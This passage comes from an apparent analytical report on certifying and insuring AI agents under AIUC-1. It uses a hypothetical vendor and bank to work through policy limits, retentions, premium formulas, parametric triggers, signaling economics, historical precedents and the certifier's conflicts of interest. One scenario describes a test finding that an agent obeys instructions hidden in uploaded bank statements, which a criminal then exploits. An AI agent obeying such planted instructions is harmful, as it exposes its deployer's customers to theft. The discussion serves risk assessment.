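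So certification makes a vendor eligible to buy cover, and a buyer should assume there is no policy until it has seen one.

Sources differ on who AIUC's policies protect. When AIUC launched in July 2025, Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, wrote that the policies would cover "customers and vendors", and Insurance Journal (2025) described liability cover for both. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* described the cover more narrowly, as something AI companies would get so that they could protect their customers. A customer can benefit from a policy without being insured under it, but whether the customer is insured determines how it gets paid.

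If Pellworth buys an ordinary liability policy, it is the insured. After the refund mistake, Corran claims from Pellworth, and Pellworth claims from the carrier. In most American states, Corran cannot sue the carrier until Corran has a judgment or settlement against Pellworth. If Pellworth denies that its agent was at fault, Corran has to prove that first.

Corran can ask Pellworth to add it to the policy as an "additional insured", which helps if a customer sues the bank over something the agent said. It helps less with the refund mistake, because Corran chose to honour the promises before anyone sued. Many liability policies don't cover payments an insured party makes voluntarily, without the insurer's consent. Corran's lawyers should therefore speak to the insurer before the bank sends money to 6,000 customers.

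The bank could also buy its own policy, since AIUC sells to organisations that deploy agents as well as to vendors. As the insured, Corran could claim directly for any losses the policy covered, but it would have to pay the premium, and Pellworth would lose a selling point.

The ElevenLabs announcement does not promise customers a right to claim directly from the insurer. Unless the policy wording gives them that right, they should expect to claim against ElevenLabs first, and ElevenLabs would then claim from its insurer.

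Pellworth will probably send Corran a "certificate of insurance", a short summary of the policy. The standard American form states that it gives the recipient no rights. Corran would then hold a product certificate and a certificate of insurance, and neither would entitle it to any money.

### The $50 million limit

AIUC advertises policies of up to $50 million. Coverager reported this as the start-up's own claim, and Why You Should Join repeated it. Trout and colleagues give the same figure as the top of the current market and cite AIUC's website among their sources. These reports support that AIUC offers such policies, but none names a customer with a $50 million policy, and ElevenLabs hasn't disclosed its limit.

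The figure seems plausible. In January 2026, Armilla AI (2026) announced limits of up to $25 million per organisation, and several carriers can together provide more cover than any one would risk alone. Kvist has said that AIUC would start with risks that cost millions or tens of millions of dollars and move to larger ones as insurers gained confidence. Trout and colleagues still consider today's limits 10 to 100 times too small for the largest deployments.

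For most buyers, the limit their vendor bought matters more than the maximum available. Pellworth's limit is $2 million, and its customers probably share it. If one faulty update costs Corran and two other banks $1.2 million each, Pellworth faces $3.6 million in claims, but its policy pays at most $2 million for the year. Some policies also count legal fees toward the limit. Corran should ask whether earlier claims have reduced Pellworth's limit.

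An aggregation clause, which says when several losses count as one, can have an even larger effect. Suppose a bad update costs ten of Pellworth's customers $90,000 each. If these losses count as ten claims, each falls below Pellworth's $100,000 retention and the insurer pays nothing. If they count as one $900,000 claim, the insurer pays $800,000.

Insurers and policyholders have long fought in court over policy wording that determines what counts as a single event. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Trout and colleagues want AI insurance policies to address this directly, for example by specifying whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

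### From test results to a premium

Insurers normally price a risk from past claims. AI agents have a short history and change quickly, so AIUC wants to use test results as well. Trout and colleagues offer this schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The insurer calculates the expected loss, which is the average yearly cost of claims, by multiplying severity (the cost of a failure), probability (the chance of a failure per unit of use) and exposure (the amount of use). It then adjusts for the agent's design, the industry it works in, and the risk that many insured companies suffer losses at the same time.

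A hypothetical vendor, larger than Pellworth, has an agent that handles 1,000,000 conversations a year. The insurer expects 10 costly errors at $8,000 each, an expected loss of $80,000. It budgets 60% of the premium for claims and the rest for commission, expenses and profit, so it charges $80,000 ÷ 0.6, or about $133,000.

Now suppose that testing and repairs cut the errors by 90%. The expected loss falls to $8,000 and the premium to about $13,000. The vendor saves $120,000 a year, which might pay for the certificate, since Kvist has agreed that certification costs between five and six figures. The bundle is most attractive in a case like this, where the vendor makes its agent safer and gets the money back through a lower premium.

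Insurers are unlikely to cut a price that far. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance for excellent security, and differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance based on engineering reports. A 25% discount would bring this vendor's premium down to $100,000. Insurers also have fixed costs, and $13,000 may not pay for reviewing the application.

The retention also complicates the example. If this vendor bears the first $100,000 of every claim, as Pellworth does, the insurer pays nothing for ten separate $8,000 errors and covers only rarer, larger losses. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year of one $1.2 million mistake. The insurer would pay $1.1 million of it, so its expected loss is $22,000 and the premium is about $37,000. Eliminating every $8,000 error would not change that premium unless the same repairs also made the $1.2 million mistake less likely.

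Insurers also charge extra for bad years. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates companies adopting AI with and without insurance, calculates the premium from the expected loss, an expense charge and a charge for a "stress" loss. The stress charge includes a weight of 2.56, and the model also applies a general pricing multiplier of 2.95. These numbers are modeling choices, so they don't measure actual market prices, but they show how far a premium can rise above the average loss.

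### A failure rate under attack is not a claims rate

The weakest step in this calculation is the insurer's assumption that there will be 10 costly errors. On The Cognitive Revolution, Dattani said that insurers could put red-teaming data on "both frequency and severity" straight into a pricing model. This is reasonable for severity. If a tester can make an agent hand over an entire customer database, the insurer knows how bad a leak could be and can estimate the cost from ordinary data breaches.

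Red teaming measures how often an attack works when someone tries it, so to estimate the frequency of losses, the insurer also has to know how often people will try. Suppose an attack succeeds 25% of the time and each success costs $8,000. If criminals try it 40 times a year, the insurer should expect 10 successes and $80,000 in losses. If they try it 4,000 times, it should expect 1,000 successes and $8 million in losses.

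Costly errors can also happen without an attack. Suppose attacks cause only 2 of the 10 errors, and the other 8 happen because the agent misreads a complicated policy. Repairs that stop 90% of successful attacks then reduce the total from 10 to 8.2. The premium falls from $133,000 to about $109,000, far above the $13,000 it would reach if attacks caused all 10 errors.

Trout and colleagues handle this better than Dattani, one of the co-authors, did on the podcast. They use red teaming to estimate how bad a failure could be, and performance evaluations, which test the agent on its ordinary work, to estimate how often failures will happen.

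That is the right kind of test, but measuring rare errors takes a very large number of trials. Suppose the 5,835 tests of ElevenLabs' agents had been randomly chosen ordinary conversations, and the agents had passed every one. By a standard statistical rule, we could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 3 in 5,835, or just over 500 per million conversations. The insurer in the example assumed 10 per million, and ruling out a higher rate than that would take about 300,000 conversations without an error. ElevenLabs' tests were also adversarial simulations, so they are weaker evidence about everyday errors than this calculation implies.

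Records of real use could fill some of the gap. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting it works in and what its customers could lose. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to see usage data from model providers, much as some car insurers track driving. From a year of Pellworth's logs, an insurer could see how many refunds its agent handled and how often staff had to correct one. But new vendors, which most need a policy to reassure buyers, have few logs.

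For now, then, the price must involve a good deal of judgement. TBPN Digest reports that Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers the data to price more precisely. An early premium may reflect how much AIUC and its carriers want the business more than how safe the agent is.

### Payouts triggered by a measured event

Dattani also described policies that would pay a pre-agreed sum when a measurement showed that an agent had misbehaved. Insurers call this parametric cover. A farm's parametric policy, for example, might pay when rainfall drops below a set level, without anyone inspecting the crops.

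For Pellworth, the policy might pay $250,000 if the agent's refunds outside the bank's written rules exceed $50,000 in any 30 days, according to the payment log. The two sides would only have to check the log, not prove negligence or add up Corran's losses, so the money could arrive in days.

The measurement may not match the actual loss. In the $1.2 million mistake, the agent promised refunds but did not pay them. The log would contain no improper payments that month, so the policy would pay nothing. When Corran later honoured the promises, its staff would have approved those payments, so the trigger might still not apply. In another month, the agent might wrongly refund $51,000 and the bank might recover nearly all of it, yet the policy would pay the full $250,000.

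A broader trigger, such as "the agent did not behave as intended", would cover more failures but also lead to the disputes that a measured event is meant to avoid. The parties also have to agree on who measures the event. If Pellworth controls the log, the carrier will want an outside check.

The insurer pays whoever is named in the policy, which would normally be Pellworth. Corran would need a clause in its own contract to receive any of the money. The public descriptions of the ElevenLabs policy don't show that it works this way.

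### Two annual products on one calendar

Kvist described the yearly certificate and the yearly policy as "layering on top of each other", but they needn't begin on the same day. For example, Pellworth could get its certificate on March 1 and then spend a month arranging insurance.

| Date | Certificate | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | AIUC issues it | Pellworth applies, using the audit report |
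| April 1 | In force | Cover begins |
| By June 1 | First quarterly test | In force |
| By September 1 | Second quarterly test | In force |
| By December 1 | Third quarterly test | In force |
| January | Renewal audit begins | Pellworth prepares its renewal application |
| March 1 | Expires unless renewed | Still in force |
| April 1 | New certificate in force, if Pellworth passed | Old policy ends and a renewal may begin |

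If the certificate costs $50,000 and the policy $60,000, Pellworth spends $110,000 a year on both, more than a quarter of what Corran pays it. That expense makes sense only if several customers care about the certificate and the policy.

An insurance application can become outdated in the month between the two start dates. Pellworth had already filled in its application when it changed models on March 20, so the application now describes the old agent. Pellworth should correct it before April 1, because a carrier that discovers an important misstatement may be able to refuse a claim or void the whole policy.

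Why You Should Join says that quarterly testing lets insurance terms follow an agent's changing risk. An annual premium usually stays fixed for the year, so an excellent result in June would not save Pellworth anything until the following April unless the policy allowed a mid-year adjustment. At renewal, the underwriter could use the year's results to see whether Pellworth kept fixing problems or did well only once.

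### When a test fails or the certificate lapses

On May 28, AIUC's testers find that Pellworth's agent obeys instructions hidden in uploaded bank statements. Pellworth needs three weeks to fix the flaw. On June 10, a criminal uses this flaw to steal $300,000 through the agent, and Corran claims the money from Pellworth.

It is unclear whether Pellworth has failed. Trout and colleagues say that AIUC-1 certification requires an agent to meet certain benchmarks, but the published July requirements give no pass marks. Mindgard adds that AIUC publishes no grace period or procedure for a vendor that fails a quarterly test. Under the model Trout and colleagues propose, a vendor that fixes its problems between rounds of testing keeps its certificate and insurance terms, while one that doesn't could face a higher premium or lose the chance to renew.

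The carrier would decide the June 10 claim based on the policy's wording. AIUC's wording isn't public, but assuming Pellworth is liable for the full $300,000, these invented conditions show how much the decision could depend on it.

| What the policy says | What happens to the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing about tests or certificates | The carrier pays $200,000 after the retention |
| Pellworth must hold a valid certificate | The carrier pays, unless AIUC had already withdrawn the certificate |
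| Pellworth must report serious test findings within ten days | The carrier may refuse or reduce the claim if Pellworth stayed silent past June 7 |
| No cover for faults that Pellworth knew about and had not repaired | The carrier pays nothing |

The last condition would be awkward for a product sold on its frequent testing, because each fault a test uncovered would suspend cover until Pellworth finished the repair. A fairer condition would give Pellworth a fixed time to make repairs, perhaps provided it switches off the affected feature in the meantime.

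The carrier might also cancel the policy. Cancellation normally doesn't affect existing claims, but if the policy covers only claims made while it is in force, Pellworth would need an extended reporting period to cover later claims for mistakes made before the cancellation. Pellworth might have to pay extra for this.

A certificate can also lapse innocently, for example if the auditor is busy the following February and AIUC doesn't renew it until March 20. The policy would still run until April 1, but if it requires a valid certificate, the carrier could dispute a loss on March 10. If English law governs the policy, the Insurance Act 2015 generally restores cover once the insured remedies the breach, and can prevent an insurer from relying on a breach that could not have made the loss more likely. American rules vary by state.

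AIUC and the carrier may have no duty to tell Corran about a serious test finding, a lapsed certificate or a cancelled policy, so the bank's contract should require Pellworth to report any of these within a few days.

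## The case for selling certification and insurance together

Corran's reviewers want someone outside Pellworth to check the agent and someone solvent to pay if it fails. AIUC's founders think one company should supply both. Kvist said on The Cognitive Revolution that vendors tend to want the certificate and the insurance "for the same purposes", which are to take risk off their customers and deploy faster.

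The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had recently asked Andrew Lee, who makes an agent called Tasklet, whether he would like to buy insurance. Lee said that the agents had behaved well so far, but that he would, if only to show the policy to large prospective customers. This account is second-hand, and Tasklet sponsored the episode, but Lee clearly wanted the policy mainly as sales material.

Dattani also combined certification and insurance because an insurer can't tell a good agent from a bad one without written requirements to compare it with. Vendors will claim to meet the requirements whether or not they do, so somebody has to check. Insurers lose money if the requirements are too lax and customers if they are too onerous. AIUC promised at its launch to tie the cost and availability of insurance to audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed*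 (2025).

Kvist thinks the need is greatest for agents because their makers promise specific results. A customer-support vendor promises to resolve a stated share of a company's tickets, and implies that its agent won't embarrass the company.

AIUC's investors make a similar argument. Emergence's *AIUC* says that speed matters "only when paired with trust". Kvist told Goldman that Nat Friedman, who led AIUC's first funding round, found customers wary of GitHub's coding assistant because of intellectual property risks when he ran the company. ElevenLabs' co-founder Mati Staniszewski more cautiously called certification "another step" towards confident deployment, InsurTech Insights reported. Another start-up, Harbor, pairs insurance with live measurement of an agent's risk, according to Disrupts' *Harbor raises $10M to insure and govern enterprise AI agents*.

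All of this depends on Kvist's view, as summarised in Sourcery's *Nat Friedman Leads $15M Seed in AIUC*, that the models already perform well enough and adoption is stalling because of a lack of trust. If Corran is hesitating because Pellworth's agent gets too many refunds wrong, the bank needs a better agent, and a certificate helps only if the testing leads to one.

### Why a bank would care about a small loss

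Corran has $60 billion in assets and could absorb a $1.2 million mistake. If the chance of that mistake is 2% a year, the expected loss is $24,000, well below Pellworth's $60,000 premium. On these numbers, the bank would do better to carry the risk itself than to pay for the policy through a higher price.

Kvist's answer is that the bank already carries the risk, even without a policy, because a bank or hospital that deploys an AI system has implicitly decided that the benefits are worth the possible losses. Labenz said everyone is "self-insured, whether we know it or not". The better argument for buying insurance is that Corran is self-insuring without knowing how likely losses are. Self-insurance alone isn't a reason to buy a policy, since big companies routinely choose to self-insure small losses.

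The 2% figure is invented, and Corran has no good way to find the real one. At 2% a year, a bank with one agent would wait 50 years on average to see the mistake, while an insurer covering 500 similar agents would see about ten a year. According to TBPN Digest, Kvist argues that risk leaders at companies like JPMorgan have to make yes-or-no decisions without the data to be confident, and that a third party that sees many companies can judge better than any one security chief.

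This is a good argument when the insurer has a lot of claims data, but AIUC doesn't yet. Dattani acknowledged that insurers may not see many of today's AI losses, because companies write them off instead of filing claims.

A large company may also want an insurer's services more than its money. Insurers carry out inspections, handle claims and check that policyholders keep their promises. The economists David Mayers and Clifford Smith used this argument in 1982 to explain why companies buy insurance when their shareholders could spread the risk themselves. Corran might reasonably value a policy backed by an experienced underwriter, even if it never expected to collect.

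Corran's risk officer gets the blame if the agent fails and little credit if it works. Suppose an agent that never failed would be worth $500,000 a year to the bank. After Pellworth's $400,000 fee and the $24,000 expected loss, the bank would gain $76,000 a year by signing. The officer gets none of that gain, so refusing would still be the safest choice for their career even if better testing halved the chance of failure.

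A certificate and an insurance policy help because, if the agent fails, the risk officer can show that an outside body tested it and that an insurer is paying some of the bill. The failure then doesn't have to mean that someone was reckless. If the officer was being too cautious, this helps the bank collect $76,000 a year that it would otherwise have missed, but it also makes a bad agent easier to approve. This is an argument from incentives, and AIUC's founders offer no measurement of how risk officers behave.

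Buyers also want some things that are unrelated to money, such as a way to stop an agent immediately. Sourcery reports that this is one of their most frequent requests and calls this kind of control a requirement for adoption. AIUC examines whether agents can be paused, but its standard makes a pause control for users optional, so buyers who want one should ask about it.

### When the buyer can't tell good agents from bad

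In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof described a used-car market in which sellers know which cars are faulty and buyers don't. Buyers will pay only what a car of average quality is worth. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep their cars, so average quality falls and buyers offer even less, until, in the worst case, nobody trades.

Suppose Pellworth has a careless rival whose agent has a 20% chance each year of making the $1.2 million mistake, compared with 2% for Pellworth's. Expected losses from the rival's agent are $240,000 a year, so it is worth $260,000 to Corran, while Pellworth's is worth $476,000. If the bank can't tell the two agents apart and thinks it is equally likely to get either one, it values each at $368,000. It therefore turns down Pellworth's agent at $400,000, even though both sides would have gained from the deal.

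Pellworth earns a 70% margin, so serving Corran costs it only $120,000 a year. It could cut its price to $360,000 and still do well. But its rival could charge the same price, so Pellworth would get nothing for its extra care. Unlike sellers of good used cars, careful software vendors are therefore probably less likely to leave the market than to stop spending money on safety that buyers can't see.

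Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) suggests a solution. In the model, employers can't observe how able a worker is, but able people find it easier to get through a degree. The degree can then separate the two groups even if it teaches them nothing, because less able people decide it isn't worth the effort. For a signal to work, it must be harder to obtain for the people it is meant to screen out, not just expensive for everyone.

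Suppose Corran would pay $400,000 for a certified agent and $260,000 for an uncertified one, which makes the certificate worth $140,000 a year. Pellworth buys one for $50,000. Its rival would have to spend another $250,000 on repairs to pass, so it doesn't get certified, and Corran can trust the certificate. But if the rival could pass by spending $20,000 on paperwork, both vendors would get certified. Corran would again value either agent at $368,000, and both vendors would have wasted the money they spent on certification.

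A real certificate has an advantage over Spence's degree because the rival's agent gets better if the rival makes the repairs. But AIUC publishes no pass marks, so outsiders can't easily tell how much worse an agent would have to be before certification became too expensive.

### Promises to pay

A warranty can also signal quality, as the economist Sanford Grossman showed in 1981. If Pellworth promised to cover all of Corran's losses from the mistake, it would pay $24,000 in an average year, while the rival would pay $240,000 under the same promise. A vendor that knows its product is bad should therefore be reluctant to offer such a warranty.

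This doesn't work if the vendor can't pay. If the rival has only $100,000, it can promise Corran $5 million and go bankrupt after paying the first $100,000. With a 20% chance of failure, the promise costs it $20,000 a year, which is less than the honest promise costs Pellworth. The rival would also lose its business, but a start-up running out of cash may not have much to lose.

Kvist called financial guarantees from a vendor's own funds "a great way to do it", but pointed out that the vendor may not have enough money to honor them. Insurance can back such guarantees instead. Trout, Dattani and Kvist use copyright as an example in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. In late 2023, Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims over what its Copilot tools produced. Within months, they write, everyone from OpenAI to Adobe offered something similar, and smaller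 vendors bought insurance to make equally credible promises.

The essay's order of events is slightly wrong, since Adobe announced an indemnity for its image generator that June, before Microsoft. The essay also names none of the smaller vendors. Still, the example shows that big software companies thought a promise to pay was worth making, and a company of Pellworth's size could not have matched Microsoft's promise alone.

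Insurance makes the promise believable, but it also weakens the signal, because Pellworth has less to lose from a bad agent once an insurer covers the loss. Corran can infer quality from the policy only if the insurer charges careless vendors more or turns them away. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, writes that "the premium becomes the audit". But a buyer doesn't normally see the premium, and the standard American certificate of insurance has no line for it.

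Corran would learn more by asking about the retention, the part of each loss that the vendor pays itself. A vendor that pays the first $100,000 of every loss still has a good reason to avoid losses, but one with a tiny retention bears very little of the risk.

### What the certificate and the policy each add

Like the bank, the insurer can't easily tell Pellworth from the careless rival. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, says insurers worry about adverse selection, in which an insurer attracts too many high-risk customers and charges them too little. Insurers respond by requiring safety standards, adjusting premiums for risk and auditing policyholders.

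With a $100,000 retention, the insurer expects to pay $22,000 a year in claims for Pellworth and $220,000 for the rival. It sets each premium so that expected claims equal 60% of it, as in the earlier pricing example.

| What the insurer knows | Pellworth's premium | Rival's premium |
|---|---|---|
| Which vendor is careful | About $37,000 | About $367,000 |
| Only that one of the two is careful | About $202,000 | About $202,000 |
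| Only the rival still wants a policy | – | About $367,000 |

At $202,000, the policy would cost half of what Corran pays Pellworth, so Pellworth would not buy it. The insurer would be left with Pellworth's less careful rival and would have to charge $367,000, which hardly anyone would pay. If the insurer could reliably identify the careful vendor from a $50,000 certificate, Pellworth could get the certificate and the policy for $87,000 in total, and the insurer would keep a low-risk customer.

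The best economic argument for selling certification and insurance together is that certification makes the insurance affordable, as well as reassuring the buyer. This only works if the insurer can trust the test results. One company doesn't have to arrange both, though AIUC's founders argue that the company's stake in the insurance keeps it honest when it certifies products.

Certification and insurance also cover different failures. Insurance can pay for a rare, expensive mistake that no test caught, but it can't bring back lost customers or the weeks managers spent answering regulators. Corran therefore also needs some evidence that the failure is unlikely.

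Testing protects better than insurance against small errors whose losses fall below the retention. *Why You Should Join* illustrates the insurance with an agent that makes several thousand dollars' worth of unauthorised refunds, but Pellworth's policy would pay nothing for that loss because it is below the retention.

Sometimes certification or insurance is enough on its own. Testing alone may be enough for something like Dattani's media-copy tool. For copyright claims, a solid promise to pay may be enough, because it addresses most of the buyer's worry and no test can settle in advance what a court will call infringement. Microsoft can make that promise credibly without an outside insurer.

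A vendor that can afford certification or insurance but not both should find out who is holding up the deal. A $2 million policy won't satisfy Corran's security team if the team is worried that a customer could trick the agent, and more red teaming won't satisfy the lawyers if their concern is Pellworth's liability cap.

### The vendor's sum

Suppose a vendor is selling an agent to a bank for $600,000 a year at a 70% margin. The contract would bring in $420,000 a year in profit, or $35,000 a month. The vendor pays $60,000 for a certificate and $13,000 for an insurance policy, $73,000 in all. It recovers that money if the certificate and policy lead the bank to sign a little over two months sooner.

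That is an attractive bet, though $13,000 is a very low premium. Pellworth's figures are worse. Its contract would earn $280,000 a year, or about $23,000 a month, and its certificate and policy cost $110,000, so Corran would have to sign nearly five months sooner for the bundle to pay for itself. Certification takes at least four weeks by the sellers' own estimates, and Pellworth needs another month to arrange the insurance. If Corran would have signed in six months anyway, the bundle could save at most about four months.

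Pellworth can use the same certificate with every buyer, which spreads the bundle's cost across deals. With four deals the size of Corran's, each would have to close only about five weeks sooner to cover that cost. The bundle could also win a deal that Pellworth would otherwise lose. With four deals of that size, it would cover its cost in the first year by raising the chance of closing each by about ten percentage points. With Corran alone, it would have to raise the chance by 39 points.

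The simple calculation also assumes that signing two months sooner brings two more months of revenue. This is true if the bank keeps the agent until a fixed date, such as when a better one comes out. If the bank would use it for three years whenever it signed, the $600,000 vendor earns the same $1.26 million in profit, but earlier. At a 10% yearly cost of capital, getting that profit earlier is worth roughly $10,500 per month saved, so the vendor would have to sign about seven months sooner to break even. A start-up that is short of cash may value getting the money early much more.

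Some costs are missing too, mainly engineers' time. Why You Should Join says the bundle lowers the total cost of assurance by replacing separate consultants. It might, but Corran will still want a SOC 2 report, which the newsletter prices at $20,000 to $60,000, so Pellworth pays for both.

The advantage may not last either. Why You Should Join predicts that once one chatbot company wins a big contract with its certificate, competitors will have to get one or risk being screened out. That would be very good for AIUC, but only the first few vendors would get faster sales for their money, and the rest would pay every year to keep up. Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, found that some founders were optimistic while others complained about a "new racket". The complaint is fair if careless companies can get certified too, but if they can't, buyers benefit from what vendors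 spend.

### Fire insurance, light bulbs and crash tests

AIUC's founders say insurers have combined certification and insurance before. In Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, Kvist calls Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company a "practical blueprint for private governance" and says the combination of insurance, standards and audits keeps reappearing. The founders' favourite examples did combine them, but under quite different arrangements.

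| Institution | Who paid for the checks | Who did them | Who insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia Contributionship, 1752 | Policyholders, who owned the company | Its own surveyors | The same company |
| Underwriters Laboratories (UL), 1894 | Insurers at first, later manufacturers | UL | Separate insurers |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 1959 | Car insurers | The institute | Separate insurers |
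| AIUC, launched 2025 | Vendors | AIUC and accredited audit firms | Outside carriers, through AIUC |

Franklin's company, the Contributionship, is the only one of the three older institutions that both inspected and insured. It surveyed houses before insuring them, and in 1781 it stopped covering houses with trees in front. In 1784, some owners who liked their trees founded a rival that would insure houses with trees for an extra charge. This supports the founders' claim that insurers can set safety rules and that competition can correct rules that are too strict.

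But the Contributionship's policyholders owned it, so a careless inspection cost them their own money. They wanted the inspection to get their homes insured, not to sell anything. A mutual society in Charleston started in the 1730s, before the Contributionship, which is often called the first American fire insurer. A great fire in 1740 ruined the Charleston society. It may be the more useful precedent for AI insurers, who worry about one faulty model causing losses at many companies at once.

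UL is a closer precedent for the certificate. Insurers backed its early work on electrical fires, and it later wrote standards and tested products for manufacturers, who used its mark to reassure buyers. Manufacturers' fees eventually replaced the insurers' money. UL shows that a test the seller pays for can become widely trusted. But it didn't also sell the manufacturers insurance, so it is weak evidence for selling the two together.

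Toyota crash-tests many of its own cars, although Kvist told Goldman that independent bodies do the testing, not Toyota. American manufacturers also certify for themselves that their cars meet federal safety standards. The government and the insurers' institute run separate tests and publish the results. The institute doesn't sell insurance, and carmakers don't buy certificates from it.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist credit the institute with contributing to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. Most of that fall came before the institute could have had much effect. According to US federal figures, deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from about 24 in 1921 to about 5 in 1960, a year after the institute was founded. The institute may well have helped with the later decline to about 1.5 in 2000, along with better roads, seat belts and drink-driving laws.

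Airbags also complicate the founders' preference for markets over top-down rules. Insurers had a financial interest in airbags and pushed hard for them, partly by going to court to get regulation. When the government dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, the insurer State Farm sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court found that the government had not justified its decision.

A better precedent for the bundle is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, when boilers often exploded. It inspected factory boilers and insured them against explosion, so factory owners got both services from one firm, much as AIUC proposes for AI agents. But Hartford paid claims from its own capital, so it lost money when its inspectors missed a crack and a boiler exploded.

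## The case for keeping the certifier apart from the insurer

If AIUC certified a bad agent, an outside carrier would pay the claim. AIUC would keep the certification fee and at worst lose some commission, unlike Hartford, which pays claims itself.

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that goes with it. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most serious problem with the scheme. The vendor pays, and chooses its own auditor. Zeltser cites Zack Korman, another security commentator, who has argued that putting so many jobs in one firm creates conflicts of interest at every step.

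The first conflict of interest is in the standard itself, because the companies AIUC certifies help to update it each quarter, as Dattani said on The Cognitive Revolution. AIUC has a good reason to consult these vendors, since they know which safeguards work, but they also have a reason to oppose requirements they would fail. AIUC also consults buyers, including risk and security leaders from JPMorgan Chase, who have little reason to want a lax standard.

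The testing has a similar problem. AIUC's smallest customer had two or three employees when they began working together, and Dattani said AIUC helped it put the required security measures in place and fix the problems the tests found. This was probably very useful to such a small company, but it meant AIUC was judging fixes it had helped make. Kvist also said there is no neat rule for when to stop testing, and that the market decides how much assurance people will pay for; in this case, the people paying are the vendors.

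If AIUC refuses Pellworth a certificate, it loses a $50,000 fee and probably also its commission on the $60,000 premium, which at 15% would be $9,000. If it passes a doubtful agent, it collects the $59,000 now, and the carrier pays most of any later claim.

Pellworth's auditor wants Pellworth to hire it again next year. The same pressure is behind the "fast and easy" SOC reports discussed in the Journal of Accountancy. Schellman says it has no conflict of interest because it works only as an assessor and never as a consultant. That removes the temptation to find faults and then sell the repairs, but Schellman still needs clients to come back. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes the same complaint about developers of the most advanced models, and proposes requiring those developers to carry liability insurance instead.

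Zeltser objects to AIUC's incentives but gives no example of AIUC passing an agent it should have failed.

### How credit ratings went wrong

Zeltser draws a comparison with credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to buy ratings by subscription. Around 1970, the agencies began charging the companies and banks that issued the bonds. With Pellworth's certificate, too, the seller pays for an opinion that the buyer relies on.

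Having issuers pay for their own ratings caused less trouble with ordinary company bonds, since no single company brought in much of the revenue of an agency like Moody's. But a few investment banks brought in a large share of the mortgage bond business. A bank would pool thousands of home loans and divide the repayments so that some investors got their money first. To sell those safer slices widely, it needed the top rating, AAA. It could show a planned deal to several agencies, find out what each would require, and pay only for the ratings it used, so an agency that was too strict lost the fee.

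The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

Shopping around can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. If three agencies estimate the losses on a pool of loans at 4%, 6% and 8%, the issuer can publish the 4% estimate and investors never see the others. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that this gets worse as assets become more complex, because honest raters then disagree more. The same could happen with AI agents, since honest testers could easily disagree about them.

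AIUC's position differs from Moody's in some important ways. Only AIUC issues AIUC-1 certificates, so if Pellworth's agent fails, Pellworth can't get the same certificate from another issuer. It can only shop around for an auditor or offer Corran a different kind of certificate. AIUC can also afford to lose a customer as small as Pellworth, though refusing a platform like ElevenLabs would hurt more. Regulations pushed many investors towards highly rated bonds whether or not they trusted the ratings, while Corran is free to ignore AIUC-1. AIUC could still come under the same pressure as Moody's, particularly if a rival certifier appears and offers an easier pass.

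### What AIUC says in reply

Labenz raised the rating-agency problem with AIUC's founders on the podcast. Kvist answered that Moody's had nothing at stake financially except trust, so it did not have to absorb the losses its ratings helped cause. AIUC would have a stake because it also sells insurance. Dattani said that after large losses "we don't get paid, or we get paid much less". Kvist added that the carriers would stop working with AIUC, which would then go out of business.

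Losses affect AIUC only by reducing its profit commission, the part of its pay that depends on the carrier's profit, and by creating a risk that carriers leave. Zeltser's summary that losses hit AIUC "directly" therefore overstates the effect.

### What a looser standard would earn

AIUC's commission terms aren't public, so these figures are invented. Suppose that under a strict standard AIUC earns $6 million in certification fees and arranges policies with $10 million in premiums. Claims come to 50% of premiums. The carrier pays AIUC a base commission of 15% of premiums, spends another 10% on its own costs, and gives AIUC 20% of the remaining profit.

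AIUC then makes the certificate easier to get and attracts 20% more business, but the new vendors are riskier, and claims rise to 60% of premiums.

| $ million | Strict standard | Looser standard |
|---|---|---|
| Premiums | 10.00 | 12.00 |
| Claims | 5.00 | 7.20 |
| Carrier's own costs | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Base commission to AIUC | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| Profit before profit commission | 2.50 | 1.80 |
| Profit commission to AIUC | 0.50 | 0.36 |
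| Certification fees to AIUC | 6.00 | 7.20 |
| **AIUC's total income** | **8.00** | **9.36** |
| **Carrier's remaining profit** | **2.00** | **1.44** |

AIUC earns $1.36 million more by loosening the standard, and the carrier earns $560,000 less. The profit commission falls, as Dattani said it would, but only by $140,000.

The insurance was supposed to counter the incentive created by the certification fees. In this example it reinforces that incentive, because AIUC's income from insurance alone rises from $2 million to $2.16 million. The base commission grows with premiums regardless of claims. Even if claims consumed the entire $12 million, AIUC would earn $9 million that year, and the carrier would lose $3 million.

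### Which terms would reverse this

A larger profit commission seems the obvious remedy, but on its own it isn't enough at any rate.

| Terms | AIUC's income, strict | AIUC's income, looser | Does loosening pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $8.00m | $9.36m | Yes |
| Profit commission of 100% | $10.00m | $10.80m | Yes |
| No commission of either kind if claims pass 55% of premiums | $8.00m | $7.20m | No |
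| Someone else certifies, same commissions | $2.00m | $2.16m | Yes, slightly |
| Someone else certifies, 5% base and 50% profit commission | $2.25m | $2.10m | No |

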